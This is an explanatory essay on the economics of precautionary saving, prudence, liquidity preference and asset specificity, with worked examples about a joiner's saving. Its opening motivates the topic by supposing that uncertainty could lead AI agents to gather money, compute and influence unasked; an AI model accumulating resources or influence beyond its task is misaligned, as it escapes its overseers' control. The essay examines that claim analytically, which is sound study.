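# Does uncertainty make money, compute and influence more attractive? Precautionary saving, liquidity preference and asset specificity

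## The claim to be tested and the terms it needs

Economists use three ideas to explain how people and firms prepare for a future they cannot foresee. Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their income is risky. Liquidity preference is the wish to hold wealth as money or as assets that can quickly be turned into money. Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value outside its present use. These ideas come from different branches of economics and hold under different conditions, though in everyday life they can all look like caution.

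A joiner who works alone does not know how many orders will come in next year, or whether her customers will want window frames, staircases or kitchens. She has £30,000 in the bank. A machine that cuts one pattern of window frame costs £20,000 and would pay for itself in a few years if the orders for frames kept coming. She puts off the purchase because she can buy the machine later if frames sell, and can spend the money on something else if they do not.

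Consumers behave in a similar way. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) asked why people so rarely contract in advance for the goods they will need. His main answer was that the consumer "does not know what he will want, and how much, and how badly". So the consumer waits, and leaves it to producers to have goods ready when he decides.

Such cases suggest a general claim that the less an agent knows about the future, the more it wants general-purpose resources, which are resources it can easily use for many different ends. An agent here is anything that chooses between options in pursuit of some end, whether a person, a household or a firm.

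If the claim held for agents in general, it would also hold for AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. No such system fully knows its future circumstances, so the claim would be a reason to expect AI agents to gather money, computing power ("compute") and influence over people, even if nobody had given them those goals.

The claim is ambiguous in two places. An agent may "know less" because the possible outcomes are more spread out, or because it has no probabilities to attach to them. It may "want more" by saving more, by holding the same savings in a form that is easier to use, or by owning what it used to buy from others. Economists can express most of these differences precisely, starting with the theory of choice under risk.

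### Expected utility and risk aversion

Early mathematicians valued a gamble by its average gain, with each possible gain weighted by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli objected in a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He imagined a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's average gain is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. If he was right about both men, a gamble's worth must depend on the circumstances of the person taking it.

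His remedy was to average utilities in place of sums of money, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person concerned. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, writes the modern rule as follows, with *p* for the probability of each outcome *O* and *u* for its utility:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + …

Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of wealth adds. Bernoulli assumed that it is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, so a ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with half the fortune. That assumption gives a logarithmic utility function, *u*(*w*) = log *w*, whose slope at wealth *w* is 1/*w*.

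In one of his examples, a player owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 of them on a fair coin. She will end with either 50 or 150, which average to the 100 she began with. The rise from 100 to 150 would add 0.41 to her utility (in natural logarithms), while the fall from 100 to 50 would take away 0.69. The gamble is worth as much to her as a sure √(50 × 150), or a little under 87 ducats. Playing this fair game therefore makes her worse off by more than 13 ducats. If she had started with 200 ducats and staked the same 50, the loss would have been a little over six.

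Risk aversion is this preference for receiving a gamble's average outcome for certain over taking the gamble. Mathematically, it is equivalent to falling marginal utility (*u*″ < 0), which means that the graph of *u* bends downwards. Someone whose graph is a straight line is risk neutral and would be indifferent to the bet, while someone whose graph bends upwards would seek it out. Risk aversion alone does not imply that a person will save more when her income becomes riskier. That depends on a further property, prudence, which describes how marginal utility itself curves.

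Bernoulli knew that marginal utility need not always fall. A prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value the second 2,000 more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli set such cases aside as exceedingly rare. That seems reasonable for merchants, but it is an observation about people, and an agent whose goal has a threshold would routinely be in the prisoner's position.

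The modern theory leaves this open. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. For instance, she must be able to compare any two gambles, and she must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As Stefánsson explains, utility in this theorem is only a numerical description of the preferences and need not correspond to anything the agent feels. The theory can therefore apply to a firm or a program as well as to a person. But the theorem doesn't fix the shape of the utility function, so a consistent agent can be averse to risk, indifferent to it or fond of it, and can be each of these at different levels of wealth.

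The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. The economist Matthew Rabin raised the best-known difficulty with the curvature account. Suppose that a person who maximises expected utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. Rabin showed that she must then also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large, which is absurd. This is a problem for explanations of caution over small sums that rely on falling marginal utility. It matters much less when a year's income or a whole business is at stake, and the standard analysis of saving under risk still relies on expected utility.

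### When a risk grows and its average does not

Suppose the joiner hears that her largest customer may leave. She will probably save more, but part of the reason is that she now expects to earn less. To isolate the effect of risk, economists keep the average fixed and move the possible outcomes further apart.

Suppose the joiner could have a guaranteed income of £40,000 or an even chance of £30,000 or £50,000. In a third prospect, a second coin toss adds £10,000 to the result of the first or subtracts it, so she receives £20,000 with probability one quarter, £40,000 with probability one half and £60,000 with probability one quarter. All three prospects average £40,000. If this income were all she had, and her utility were Bernoulli's, they would be worth £40,000, about £38,700 and about £37,200 to her.

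Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked what it means in general for one prospect *Y* to be riskier than another, *X*, with the same average. They considered three plausible answers:

- *Y* has the same distribution as *X* plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value *X* has taken.
- *Y* results from *X* when one shifts probability from the centre to the tails and leaves the average alone (a "mean-preserving spread"), or from a series of such shifts.
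- Everyone who is risk averse prefers *X* to *Y*, or at least does not prefer *Y*.

They proved that the three are equivalent. Variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, is not equivalent to them, as two more incomes for the joiner illustrate. The first pays £44,000 with probability nine tenths and £4,000 with probability one tenth. The second pays £25,000 or £55,000 with equal chances. Both average £40,000, and the second has the larger variance (its standard deviation is £15,000 against £12,000). Yet with Bernoulli's utility the second is worth about £37,100 and the first only about £34,600, because the first carries a small chance of near-ruin. A risk-averse person who cared only about average and variance would choose the first.

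Neither of those incomes is riskier than the other in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. Their ranking orders only some pairs of prospects. So "the less an agent knows about the future" has a clear meaning when noise has been added to a prospect, but may have none when two prospects merely differ in shape.

### Risk with probabilities and uncertainty without them

Every comparison so far has assumed that the agent has probabilities to work with. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. In Stefánsson's example, a roulette player knows that the ball has one chance in 37 of landing on number 5, but someone who bets on a football match has no such figure, since the result may depend on whether a hot-tempered midfielder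 gets sent off. Stefánsson uses "unawareness" for the still worse position in which the agent cannot even list the possible outcomes. A decision about an untried technology may be like this.

Writers use "uncertainty" in different senses. Economists who write about "income uncertainty" often mean risk in Knight's sense. The survey entry *Decision Theory* describes a convention that uses "uncertainty" when the agent can form a subjective judgement of the probabilities and "ignorance" when she cannot.

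How much the distinction matters for behaviour is disputed, and Knight was more cautious about it than his reputation suggests. He held that when only a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person forms an estimate, expresses it as a probability and acts on it as on any other. He added that sensible people seldom treat one case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when their whole fortune or their life depends on it. If he was right about single cases, results about risk also apply to unmeasurable uncertainty, with the agent's own estimates in place of known probabilities. If an agent cannot form estimates at all, the notion of a mean-preserving spread does not apply, because there is no mean to hold fixed.

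Knight also listed ways of meeting uncertainty, and a reserve of money is not among them. His methods are to group many cases together so that errors cancel, hand the uncertainty to people better placed to bear it, spread a loss over many people, try to control the future, try to predict it better, or move into a safer line of business. Several of these can substitute for wealth. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost, and insurance costs 800 rubles. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should insure the goods only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. An agent with access to insurance therefore has less need of a large reserve.

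### From general-purpose to specific

Resources range from general-purpose ones, such as the joiner's bank balance, to specific assets, such as the window-frame machine. Specific assets are worth much more in their present use, or with their present partner, than in the next best one. Most things that people own lie somewhere between. If the machine is worth £20,000 to the joiner while she makes frames, and the best offer from another buyer is £6,000, then £14,000 of its value depends on her continuing to make them. Her van, which any tradesman could use, might lose a tenth of its value if she sold it.

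The vocabulary comes largely from Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why firms make some things and buy others. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), contrasts generic assets with specific ones, which lose productive value when their owners redeploy them to other uses and users. In a separate overview for students, *Transaction cost economics* (2009), he writes asset specificity as *k*, with *k* = 0 for a general-purpose technology and *k* > 0 for a special-purpose one.

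Besides machines, Williamson counts skills, locations, brand names and capacity that a supplier has built for one customer. Some assets become specific gradually, as when a worker learns the ways of one firm and would have to start again elsewhere. Specificity is also partly a choice, because a firm can often redesign a product to need fewer specialised parts, at some sacrifice in performance. The joiner faces the same trade-off. A machine that does only one job presumably does it better than a general-purpose saw, so she gives up that advantage if she keeps her options open.

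### Amount, form and control

The joiner decided to keep £30,000 of her past income and to hold it as money in the bank. She could also have considered whether to keep buying from the suppliers she depends on. Suppose one local glazier makes all the glass units for her frames. She can order from him as needed, sign a long contract with him, or buy his business.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that a person first decides how much of his income to reserve for the future, and then in what form to hold it, either keeping it as money or parting with it for a time in return for interest. He accused earlier writers on interest of attending to the first decision and neglecting the second. He pointed out that someone who hoards his savings in cash earns no interest, "though he saves just as much as before".

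The theory of consumption and saving deals with the amount people save. Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, define precautionary saving as the additional saving that results from knowing that future income is risky. In the standard model they set out, a consumer starts a period with resources *m*, spends *c*, and carries the remainder *a* = *m* − *c* into the next period. The remainder grows by a fixed interest factor *R*, and the consumer also receives an uncertain labour income *y*, so next period's resources are *Ra* + *y*. The consumer has only one asset in which to save, so the question of what form to save in cannot arise.

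Liquidity preference, which belongs to monetary economics, and later work on the value of keeping options open both concern the form in which people hold wealth. That form can change while the total stays the same. For example, the joiner might respond to a worrying year by selling the van and banking the proceeds, which would make her no richer.

Control is the subject of transaction cost economics, Williamson's field, which studies the costs of making and keeping agreements. The field began with Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 when a firm makes something itself and when it buys from others. Williamson answered that buying on the market usually works well when the assets involved are generic, but that common ownership becomes more advantageous as the parties come to depend on each other's specific assets and as disturbances upset their agreements. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen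 and Miettinen, 2024) models the same choice formally. In the model, suppliers own their assets and sell on the open market when sunk costs (costs that nobody can recover) are low. When sunk costs are high, the outcome depends on how closely the asset is tied to one relationship. Influence over other people, as distinct from money, comes closest to this third decision, about control.

The same event may push the three decisions in different directions. If the joiner buys the glazier's business, she secures a supply she needs, but she spends cash she could have used for other things and ties more of her wealth to window frames. Evidence that people save more when their incomes are risky therefore does not show whether they will keep the savings in cash, or whether they will want to own the businesses that supply them.

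## Prudence: when income risk raises saving

Risk aversion alone does not make a person save more when her income becomes riskier. Carroll and Kimball trace the standard analysis of precautionary saving to a two-period model in Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968). Sandmo's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (1970) compared risk to income with risk to the savings themselves. Kimball's *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1989) gave a way to measure how strongly saving responds to income risk.

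### The two-period problem

In the simplest version a person lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in the first. Kimball sets interest to zero, holds hours of work fixed and assumes that no limit on borrowing binds, since such limits can cause saving of their own. Let *w* be what she has in hand plus the average of her later income, and let *y* be the amount by which later income turns out above or below that average. If she spends *c* now, she will have *w* − *c* + *y* to spend later. She chooses *c* to maximise

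*u*(*c*) + E[*v*(*w* − *c* + *y*)],

where *u* and *v* are her utility functions for now and later, and E stands for the average over the possible values of *y*. At the best choice, one more unit spent now adds as much utility as she can expect it to add later:

*u*′(*c*) = E[*v*′(*w* − *c* + *y*)].

Risk affects only the right-hand side. Suppose she chooses *c* believing that her later income is certain, then learns that it is risky. If the risk raises expected marginal utility later, saving a unit is now worth more than spending it, so she cuts her spending until the two sides are equal again. If the risk leaves expected marginal utility unchanged, she has no reason to change her plan, however much she dislikes the risk.

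A standard result called Jensen's inequality tells us which case applies. When the graph of a function bends upwards (the function is "convex"), the average of the function over several values is at least as large as the function at their average. For the marginal utility function this means

E[*v*′(*w* − *c* + *y*)] ≥ *v*′(*w* − *c*)

for every risk *y* that averages zero, provided that *v*′ is convex, or equivalently that the third derivative *v*‴ is never negative. The converse holds too. If *v*′ bends downwards over some range of wealth, a small risk within that range lowers expected marginal utility, and the person saves less. So convex marginal utility is exactly the condition under which income risk never reduces saving, whatever the risk and whatever her wealth.

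Kimball named this property prudence to suggest a readiness to "prepare and forearm oneself". A risk-averse person's marginal utility falls as wealth rises. If the person is also prudent, it falls more slowly at higher levels of wealth.

### A worked example

Suppose the joiner has 100 now, is certain to receive 100 later, and has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility in both periods. With no interest and no impatience, she spends 100 now and 100 later.

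Now let her later income be 50 or 150 with equal chances. If she went on spending 100 now, her marginal utility later would be 1/50 in the bad case and 1/150 in the good one. These average 0.0133, while her marginal utility now is only 0.01. The bad outcome raises marginal utility by much more than the good outcome lowers it, so she should save something. Her best plan solves

1/*c* = ½ × 1/(150 − *c*) + ½ × 1/(250 − *c*),

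which gives *c* ≈ 88.8. The risk has made her put aside about 11.2, although her expected income is what it was before.

With quadratic utility, income risk does not raise saving. Suppose her marginal utility is 200 − *c*, a straight line. The bad outcome raises marginal utility later from 100 to 150 and the good one lowers it from 100 to 50, so the average is still 100 and she still spends 100 now. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because she plans as if the average income were certain. She is still averse to the risk and would pay to be rid of it, but the risk does not make an extra unit of saving worth more to her. Linear utility also rules out precautionary saving. An agent that cares only about the expected total has the same marginal utility at every level of wealth, so making its income riskier without changing the average gives it no reason to save more.

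Absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, is the usual measure of how much someone dislikes risk. For a small risk, multiplying it by half the variance gives roughly what they would pay to avoid the risk. Kimball's measure of absolute prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, has the same form, with each derivative one order higher. The table applies four utility functions to the joiner's problem, with *c* for consumption. Under the first three, she is equally risk averse when consumption is 100.

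| Utility function | Marginal utility | Absolute risk aversion at 100 | Absolute prudence at 100 | Spending now if later income is 50 or 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 200 − *c* | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | e^(−*c*/100) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 94.0 |
| Logarithmic | 1/*c* | 0.01 | 0.02 | 88.8 |
| Constant relative risk aversion of 2 | 1/*c*² | 0.02 | 0.03 | 85.2 |

Relative risk aversion and relative prudence are their absolute counterparts multiplied by consumption. If relative risk aversion is constant at γ, relative prudence is γ + 1. For logarithmic utility, γ = 1, so relative prudence is 2.

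A risk-averse person could respond to income risk by saving less. If her marginal utility were 40,000 − *c*², it would fall faster and faster as she spent more. In the joiner's problem, risk would lower its expected value later from 30,000 to 27,500, so she would spend more now. The consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not rule this out.

Comparing whole utility functions, as the table does, requires some caution because the curvature of a utility function also affects how a person wants to spread her spending over time when nothing is risky. The joiner earns no interest and is not impatient, so all four versions of her start from the same plan. With interest or impatience, the starting plans can differ. Bauer and Buchholz (2008), in *How Changing Prudence and Risk Aversion Affect Optimal Saving*, found that greater prudence alone raises saving only for certain combinations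 of the interest rate and the rate at which people discount the future.

### How strong the response is

To measure the response, Kimball asks how much extra wealth would bring a person's present spending back to where it was before the risk appeared. He calls this the precautionary premium. For small risks it is approximately

absolute prudence × half the variance of the risk.

The joiner's income differs from its average by 50 either way, so the variance is 2,500. With logarithmic utility, her absolute prudence is 2/100, and the formula gives a premium of 0.02 × 1,250 = 25. Without risk, she spends half of any extra wealth now and half later, so losing 25 of wealth would reduce her spending now by 12.5. The exact reduction was 11.2, and the exact premium is about 20.7. The approximation is fairly close, even though a swing of half her income is not a small risk. For large risks, Kimball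 gives a comparison instead of a formula. If one person is more prudent than another at every level of wealth, the more prudent person has a larger precautionary premium for every risk.

Compensating someone for a risk doesn't necessarily undo its effect on saving. A payment of about 11.5 would leave the joiner as well off with the risky income as she was with the safe one. But she would then spend only about 95 now, and it would take a payment of 20.7 to bring her spending back to 100. She would pay up to about 12.2 for insurance that removed the risk altogether, and even after paying that much she would spend 93.9 now instead of 88.8.

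Kimball shows that this pattern holds whenever absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. The precautionary premium then exceeds the premium that risk aversion alone would require. Economists usually regard falling absolute risk aversion as a safe assumption about people, since the rich tend to put more money into risky investments and it seems reasonable that they would pay less to insure against a given loss. It is also a stronger condition than prudence, because it requires *u*‴ to be at least (*u*″)²/*u*′, which is positive, whereas prudence requires only that *u*‴ not be negative. So anyone whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth is prudent, and this is probably the best general reason to expect prudence in people. Because it rests on how people behave, expecting prudence from an agent with other preferences would require a separate argument.

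How the response changes with wealth depends on the utility function. Suppose the joiner had 1,000 in hand and an average later income of 1,000, with the same risk of 50 either way. With logarithmic utility, she would cut her spending by only about 1.25, because her absolute prudence has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. With constant absolute risk aversion, she would still cut it by 6. Where absolute prudence falls with wealth, income risk also makes a person spend a larger share of any windfall, because extra wealth reduces the need for precautionary saving. In the original logarithmic example, she would spend about 0.55 of one extra unit now, compared with 0.50 without the risk.

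### Bad news that also lowers the average

All this concerns risks that leave average income unchanged. But people often call a job riskier when its holder is more likely to lose it, which also lowers expected income. *Changes in Risk and the Demand for Saving* (Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2008) shows that risk aversion is enough to raise saving in that case. Suppose the joiner has quadratic utility, and therefore no prudence, and learns that her later income will be 100 with probability nine tenths and zero otherwise. Her expected later income falls to 90, and she cuts her current spending from 100 to 95.

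Several empirical studies use the chance of unemployment as their measure of risk. If people in such a study save more as their jobs become less secure, the result is equally consistent with a prudent and an imprudent population. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger show that prudence also doesn't guarantee more saving when a risk becomes more dangerous but keeps the same average and variance, as when a small chance of a very large loss replaces a moderate chance of a moderate loss. Whether saving rises in that case depends on the fourth derivative of utility.

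### Prudence without derivatives

Few people have any intuition about the third derivative of their utility function. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, therefore define prudence by a choice between two lotteries. A person must face two unwelcome things, a certain loss *k* and a gamble that averages zero. A coin toss decides how they fall:

- In lottery B, heads brings the loss and tails brings the gamble.
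- In lottery A, heads brings neither and tails brings both.

A person is prudent if she likes B at least as much as A, whatever her wealth, the loss and the gamble.

Suppose she owns 100, the loss is 40, and the gamble adds or subtracts 50 with equal probability. Lottery B leaves her with 60 half the time, and with 50 or 150 a quarter of the time each. Lottery A leaves her with 100 half the time, and with 10 or 110 a quarter of the time each. Both have an average of 80 and the same variance, so someone who looked only at these two figures would be indifferent. The prudent person takes B because she would rather face the gamble when she has 100 than when the loss has already reduced her wealth to 60.

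This amounts to the same condition as convex marginal utility. Define the change in utility from adding a gamble ε to wealth *x* as

E[*u*(*x* + ε)] − *u*(*x*).

For a risk-averse person this expression is negative, and Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger call its size the "pain" of the risk. Preferring B means that the gamble causes less pain at wealth *x* than at the lower wealth *x* − *k*. If this holds for every *x* and *k*, the expression must rise with wealth, so its slope, E[*u*′(*x* + ε)] − *u*′(*x*), cannot be negative, which is the inequality from the saving problem. The saver cannot choose when her income risk arrives, but she can move wealth into that period to make the risk easier to bear.

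With the lottery definition, experimenters can test for prudence by offering people choices between lotteries, without estimating a utility function. The definition also makes sense for people who do not maximise expected utility. It shows that prudence is separate from risk aversion, since someone who enjoys gambles could still be prudent if she prefers to take them when she is rich.

### When the savings themselves are at risk

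Sandmo began with two remarks that seem to contradict each other. The economist Kenneth Boulding expected a man with a safe job to save less than a man with an uncertain one. Alfred Marshall blamed the thriftlessness of former times on insecurity, because peasants who saw someone more powerful take a neighbour's small store learned to enjoy what they had while they could. Sandmo's answer was that Boulding had in mind uncertain income, which leaves savings as the part of the future a person can count on, while Marshall had in mind a risk to the savings themselves, so that a person who saves more has more to lose.

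For comparison, suppose the joiner has 200 in hand and no later income, and each unit she saves becomes either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances. If she spends 100 now, she will have 50 or 150 later, as before. But an extra unit saved brings her 0.5 when she is poor and needs it more, and 1.5 when she is rich and needs it less, instead of one unit in both cases. With logarithmic utility, the expected value of that extra unit is ½ × 0.5/50 + ½ × 1.5/150 = 0.01, which equals her marginal utility from spending now. She therefore spends 100, as she would if each unit saved were certain to keep its value.

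In general, if *s* is the amount she saves and *R* is what each unit becomes, the condition for the best plan is

*u*′(*c*) = E[*R* *v*′(*sR*)].

Jensen's inequality now applies to *R* *v*′(*sR*) as a function of *R*, whose second derivative has the same sign as relative prudence minus 2. A wider spread of returns with the same average therefore raises saving if relative prudence is above 2 and lowers it if relative prudence is below 2. With constant relative risk aversion γ, the dividing line is γ = 1, as Sandmo reports.

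Someone can therefore be prudent and still respond to return risk by saving less. A person with square-root utility, for which γ = ½ and relative prudence is 1.5, cuts present spending from 100 to 91.1 when she faces the joiner's income risk but raises it to 103.5 when she faces the return risk. If γ is 2, she cuts spending in both cases, to 85.2 under the income risk and 92.8 under the return risk.

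Sandmo attributes the ambiguity to two opposing effects. Riskier returns make a person less willing to expose her resources to loss, which he calls the substitution effect. They also make very low consumption more likely, so she needs to save more to protect herself, which he calls the income effect. He thought Marshall's remark covered only the substitution effect.

Many things that people store carry return risk. Grain spoils, machines become obsolete, inflation erodes money, and governments and thieves take property. These risks usually lower the average return and make it more variable. Suppose that each unit the joiner saves either keeps its value or loses half of it, with equal chances. With square-root utility, she saves about 84 of her 200 instead of 100. With logarithmic utility she still saves 100. With γ = 2 she saves about 110, even though each unit saved now returns less on average,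 because she has nothing else to live on later.

If she also expects some safe income later, the threshold for relative prudence rises to 2 divided by the share of her later resources that comes from savings. When savings supply half of those resources, a wider spread of returns makes her save more only if relative prudence exceeds 4, which means γ must exceed 3. An agent with safe income is therefore more easily discouraged from storing something that may lose its value. If the main uncertainty about a resource is its future value, more uncertainty can be a reason to accumulate less of it.

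Farmers and business owners have more variable incomes than employees, and Sandmo noted that they appeared to save more. This is not clear evidence that income risk raises saving, because a farmer's later income depends on how much he has put into the farm. His case has more to do with return risk, for which the theory makes no definite prediction.

### Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time

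In the standard model, the curvature of utility determines both how much a person dislikes uncertain consumption and how much she dislikes consumption that is uneven over time. Someone might well accept a high salary this year and a low one next year without much complaint but hate to gamble on either, and expected utility with a single utility curve cannot describe her preferences.

Kimball and Weil (1992), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, use preferences that separate a person's attitude to risk from her attitude to time. The person first replaces her risky later consumption with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount she would accept in its place. This step uses only her attitude to risk. She then weighs that amount against present consumption, using only her attitude to time. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution describes this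 attitude to time by measuring how readily she shifts consumption between periods when the interest rate changes.

If relative risk aversion is constant at γ and the elasticity is *s* (no longer the amount saved), the counterpart of relative prudence for small risks is

γ(1 + *s*).

In the standard model *s* must equal 1/γ, so the expression reduces to γ + 1. If *s* can vary freely, two people with the same attitude to risk may differ a good deal in their precautionary saving. With γ = 4, the expression equals 5 in the standard model, 8 if *s* is 1, and close to 4 if *s* is close to zero.

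A person who is more willing to move consumption through time therefore responds more strongly to income risk. The joiner's problem shows why. If she keeps Bernoulli's attitude to risk and insists that present consumption equal the certainty equivalent of later consumption, she spends 93.75 now, a cut of 6.25. In the standard logarithmic case, she accepts a less even path and cuts her spending by 11.2, because extra savings are especially useful while the risk is present.

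Certainty equivalence also holds in fewer cases than the quadratic example suggested. Kimball and Weil show that a person whose attitude to risk is quadratic will generally change her saving when her income becomes risky. Whether she saves more or less depends on how her aversion to uneven consumption over time compares with her aversion to risk. The sign of the utility function's third derivative determines the direction only when the same function describes both attitudes.

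For return risk, the separation shows where the threshold of γ = 1 comes from. With constant relative risk aversion and no later income, a person treats a risky return much as she would treat a lower certain one. A lower return makes her save more if her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures her willingness to shift consumption over time, is below 1, and less if it is above 1. In the standard model, this elasticity is below 1 exactly when γ is above 1, so the threshold appears to concern risk aversion even though it depends on her willingness to shift consumption over time. Selden and Wei (2018), in *Capital Risk*, conclude that prudence is largely irrelevant to this kind of saving. They prefer not to call it precautionary, because the saver creates the risk by her own investment.

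Selden and Wei instead study what happens when a person who could only save safely gains access to a risky asset with a higher average return. In the simplest case, she saves more if the elasticity is above 1, the reverse of the condition for Sandmo's problem. The two results are consistent because making a person's only asset riskier worsens the terms on which she can save, while offering her an additional asset improves them. Even if she saves more in total, she may not hold more of the safe asset. In one of their examples, she would hold more of it only if the elasticity were about 5, which they regard as unrealistic.

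The choice of assets may matter for income risk too. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Two Observations on Risk and Precautionary Saving*, argue that once a saver can hold at least one other asset, prudence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risky income to make her save more. For example, if the joiner could buy an asset that paid out in years when orders failed, she might change which assets she owned but not how much she saved.

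## How large precautionary holdings become

The two-period model shows how a risk changes the joiner's saving this year, but it takes her starting wealth as given. Predicting how much she will eventually hold requires a model that covers many years, with each year's saving becoming part of the next year's starting wealth. In their survey, Carroll and Kimball call the stock that precautionary saving has built up over time "precautionary wealth".

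A longer horizon also makes it matter whether she can borrow.

### Why a borrowing limit creates a precautionary motive

Someone who can borrow after a bad year can spread the loss over several years, but if nobody will lend to her, the whole loss falls on that year's spending. Deaton's *Household Saving in LDCs* (less developed countries) treats being unable to borrow as a separate reason to save. He thinks it matters little to patient people, who build up assets anyway, and a great deal to people who are impatient or poor.

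A precautionary motive can arise even when the utility function alone provides none. Suppose the joiner has the quadratic utility from the earlier example, with marginal utility 200 − *c*, so income risk by itself does not change her saving. She now lives for three periods, the interest rate is zero, and she gives each period equal weight. She earns 100 in the first period, 50 or 150 with equal chances in the second, and 100 in the third.

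If she can borrow freely, she spends 100 in the first period. If the second period is bad, she has 50 and will receive 100 in the third, so she borrows 25 and spends 75 in each. If the second period is good, she spends 125 in each. Her marginal utility in the second period is 125 if it is bad and 75 if it is good. The average is 100, the same as in the first period, so she has no reason to save.

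Now suppose that nobody will lend to her in the second period. If she has saved nothing, a bad result forces her to live on 50, and her marginal utility is 150 instead of 125. The average over the two cases rises to 112.5, so she should save an amount *s* that solves

100 + *s* = ½(150 − *s*) + ½(75 − *s*/2),

which gives *s* ≈ 7.1.

The two terms on the right show where the motive comes from. When she would like to borrow and cannot, she spends any extra unit of wealth at once, and her marginal utility falls by 1. When she has enough that she doesn't want to borrow, she divides the extra unit between two periods, and her marginal utility falls by only ½. Marginal utility therefore falls faster with wealth below 100 than above it. This kink makes marginal utility convex in wealth, so Jensen's inequality applies as it does for a prudent person.

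Carroll and Kimball (2001), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, prove that the effect of such a kink carries back to earlier periods. With quadratic utility, it applies at every level of wealth from which the limit may or may not bind later. The limit would not have affected the joiner if she had started with 300, because she would never have needed to borrow. But people who might need to borrow can save for years because of a limit they never reach. Carroll and Kimball suggest that this may be why so many households name precaution as their main reason for saving, although relatively few report ever having been unable to borrow.

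A second restriction can remove the precautionary motive that the first one created. Suppose the joiner's landlord requires her to end the second period with at least 50 in a deposit, which she gets back in the third. Whether her second period is good or bad, she would now like to spend more than the rule allows, so she would spend any extra unit of wealth at once. The kink now lies outside the range of wealth she could have. She saves 25 in the first period. Her total saving has gone up, but none of it is precautionary, because she would save the same 25 if her second-period income were certain to be 100.

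In a later paper with the same title, Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2021) show that this can happen with risks as well as restrictions. Once one of them has created a precautionary motive, another can weaken it at some levels of wealth, so separate reasons for caution do not simply add up. Carroll and Kimball (2001) give the example of a retired person who cannot borrow against a public pension. Without other risks, she would spend all her assets and then live on the pension. If she might need to pay for a nursing home, she may save so much that the borrowing limit no longer affects her.

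It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is prudent or unable to borrow. A person with logarithmic utility who has even a tiny chance of earning nothing will never choose to go into debt, because her marginal utility would be infinite if repaying left her nothing to spend. The same 2001 paper describes a kind of income risk that, in the limit, leads to the same spending as a borrowing constraint.

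### The buffer-stock target

In the standard models, impatience limits how much wealth a prudent person accumulates, even if she faces new risks every year. Deaton (1991), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, showed that relatively impatient people who cannot borrow use their assets as a buffer stock, a reserve that protects their spending in bad years. Carroll (1992) described similar behaviour without a borrowing limit. In his model, people save when their wealth is below a target, because fear outweighs impatience, and spend some of it when they are above the target, because impatience then outweighs fear.

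Carroll and Kimball's survey uses an especially simple version. A worker earns a fixed income *y* each year but always has the same probability *p* of losing her work for good, after which she must live on her assets. She weights next year's utility by β, where β below 1 means she is impatient. With logarithmic utility and no interest, we can calculate her target *a* by hand.

At the target her wealth stays the same from one year to the next while she keeps her job, so she spends exactly what she earns. One more unit spent now adds 1/*y* to her utility. If she saves it and still has her job next year, it adds 1/*y* then. If she has lost her job, it adds more. A person who lives on assets *a* with no income spends a fraction 1 − β of them each year, so an extra unit is worth 1/((1 − β)*a*). At the target she gains nothing by moving a unit between the two years:

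1/*y* = β[(1 − *p*)/*y* + *p*/((1 − β)*a*)].

Rearranging gives the target in years of income:

*a*/*y* = β*p* / [(1 − β)(1 − β + β*p*)].

If she holds less than the target, the last term in the first equation is larger. Saving a unit is then worth more than spending it, so she spends less than she earns. If she holds more, that term is smaller and her impatience leads her to spend more than she earns. Either way, her wealth moves back towards the target. The table gives the target for different degrees of patience and risk.

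| Weight on next year (β) | 1% yearly risk of losing work | 2% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8 years' income | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 66 | 83 |

Each target is finite, but a very patient worker would want more than she could save in a lifetime. Patience makes more difference here than risk. Raising the risk from 1% to 5% roughly triples the target when β is 0.95, while raising β from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than forty when the risk is 2%. Part of the effect of a higher *p* comes from lower expected income, which would raise saving even without prudence.

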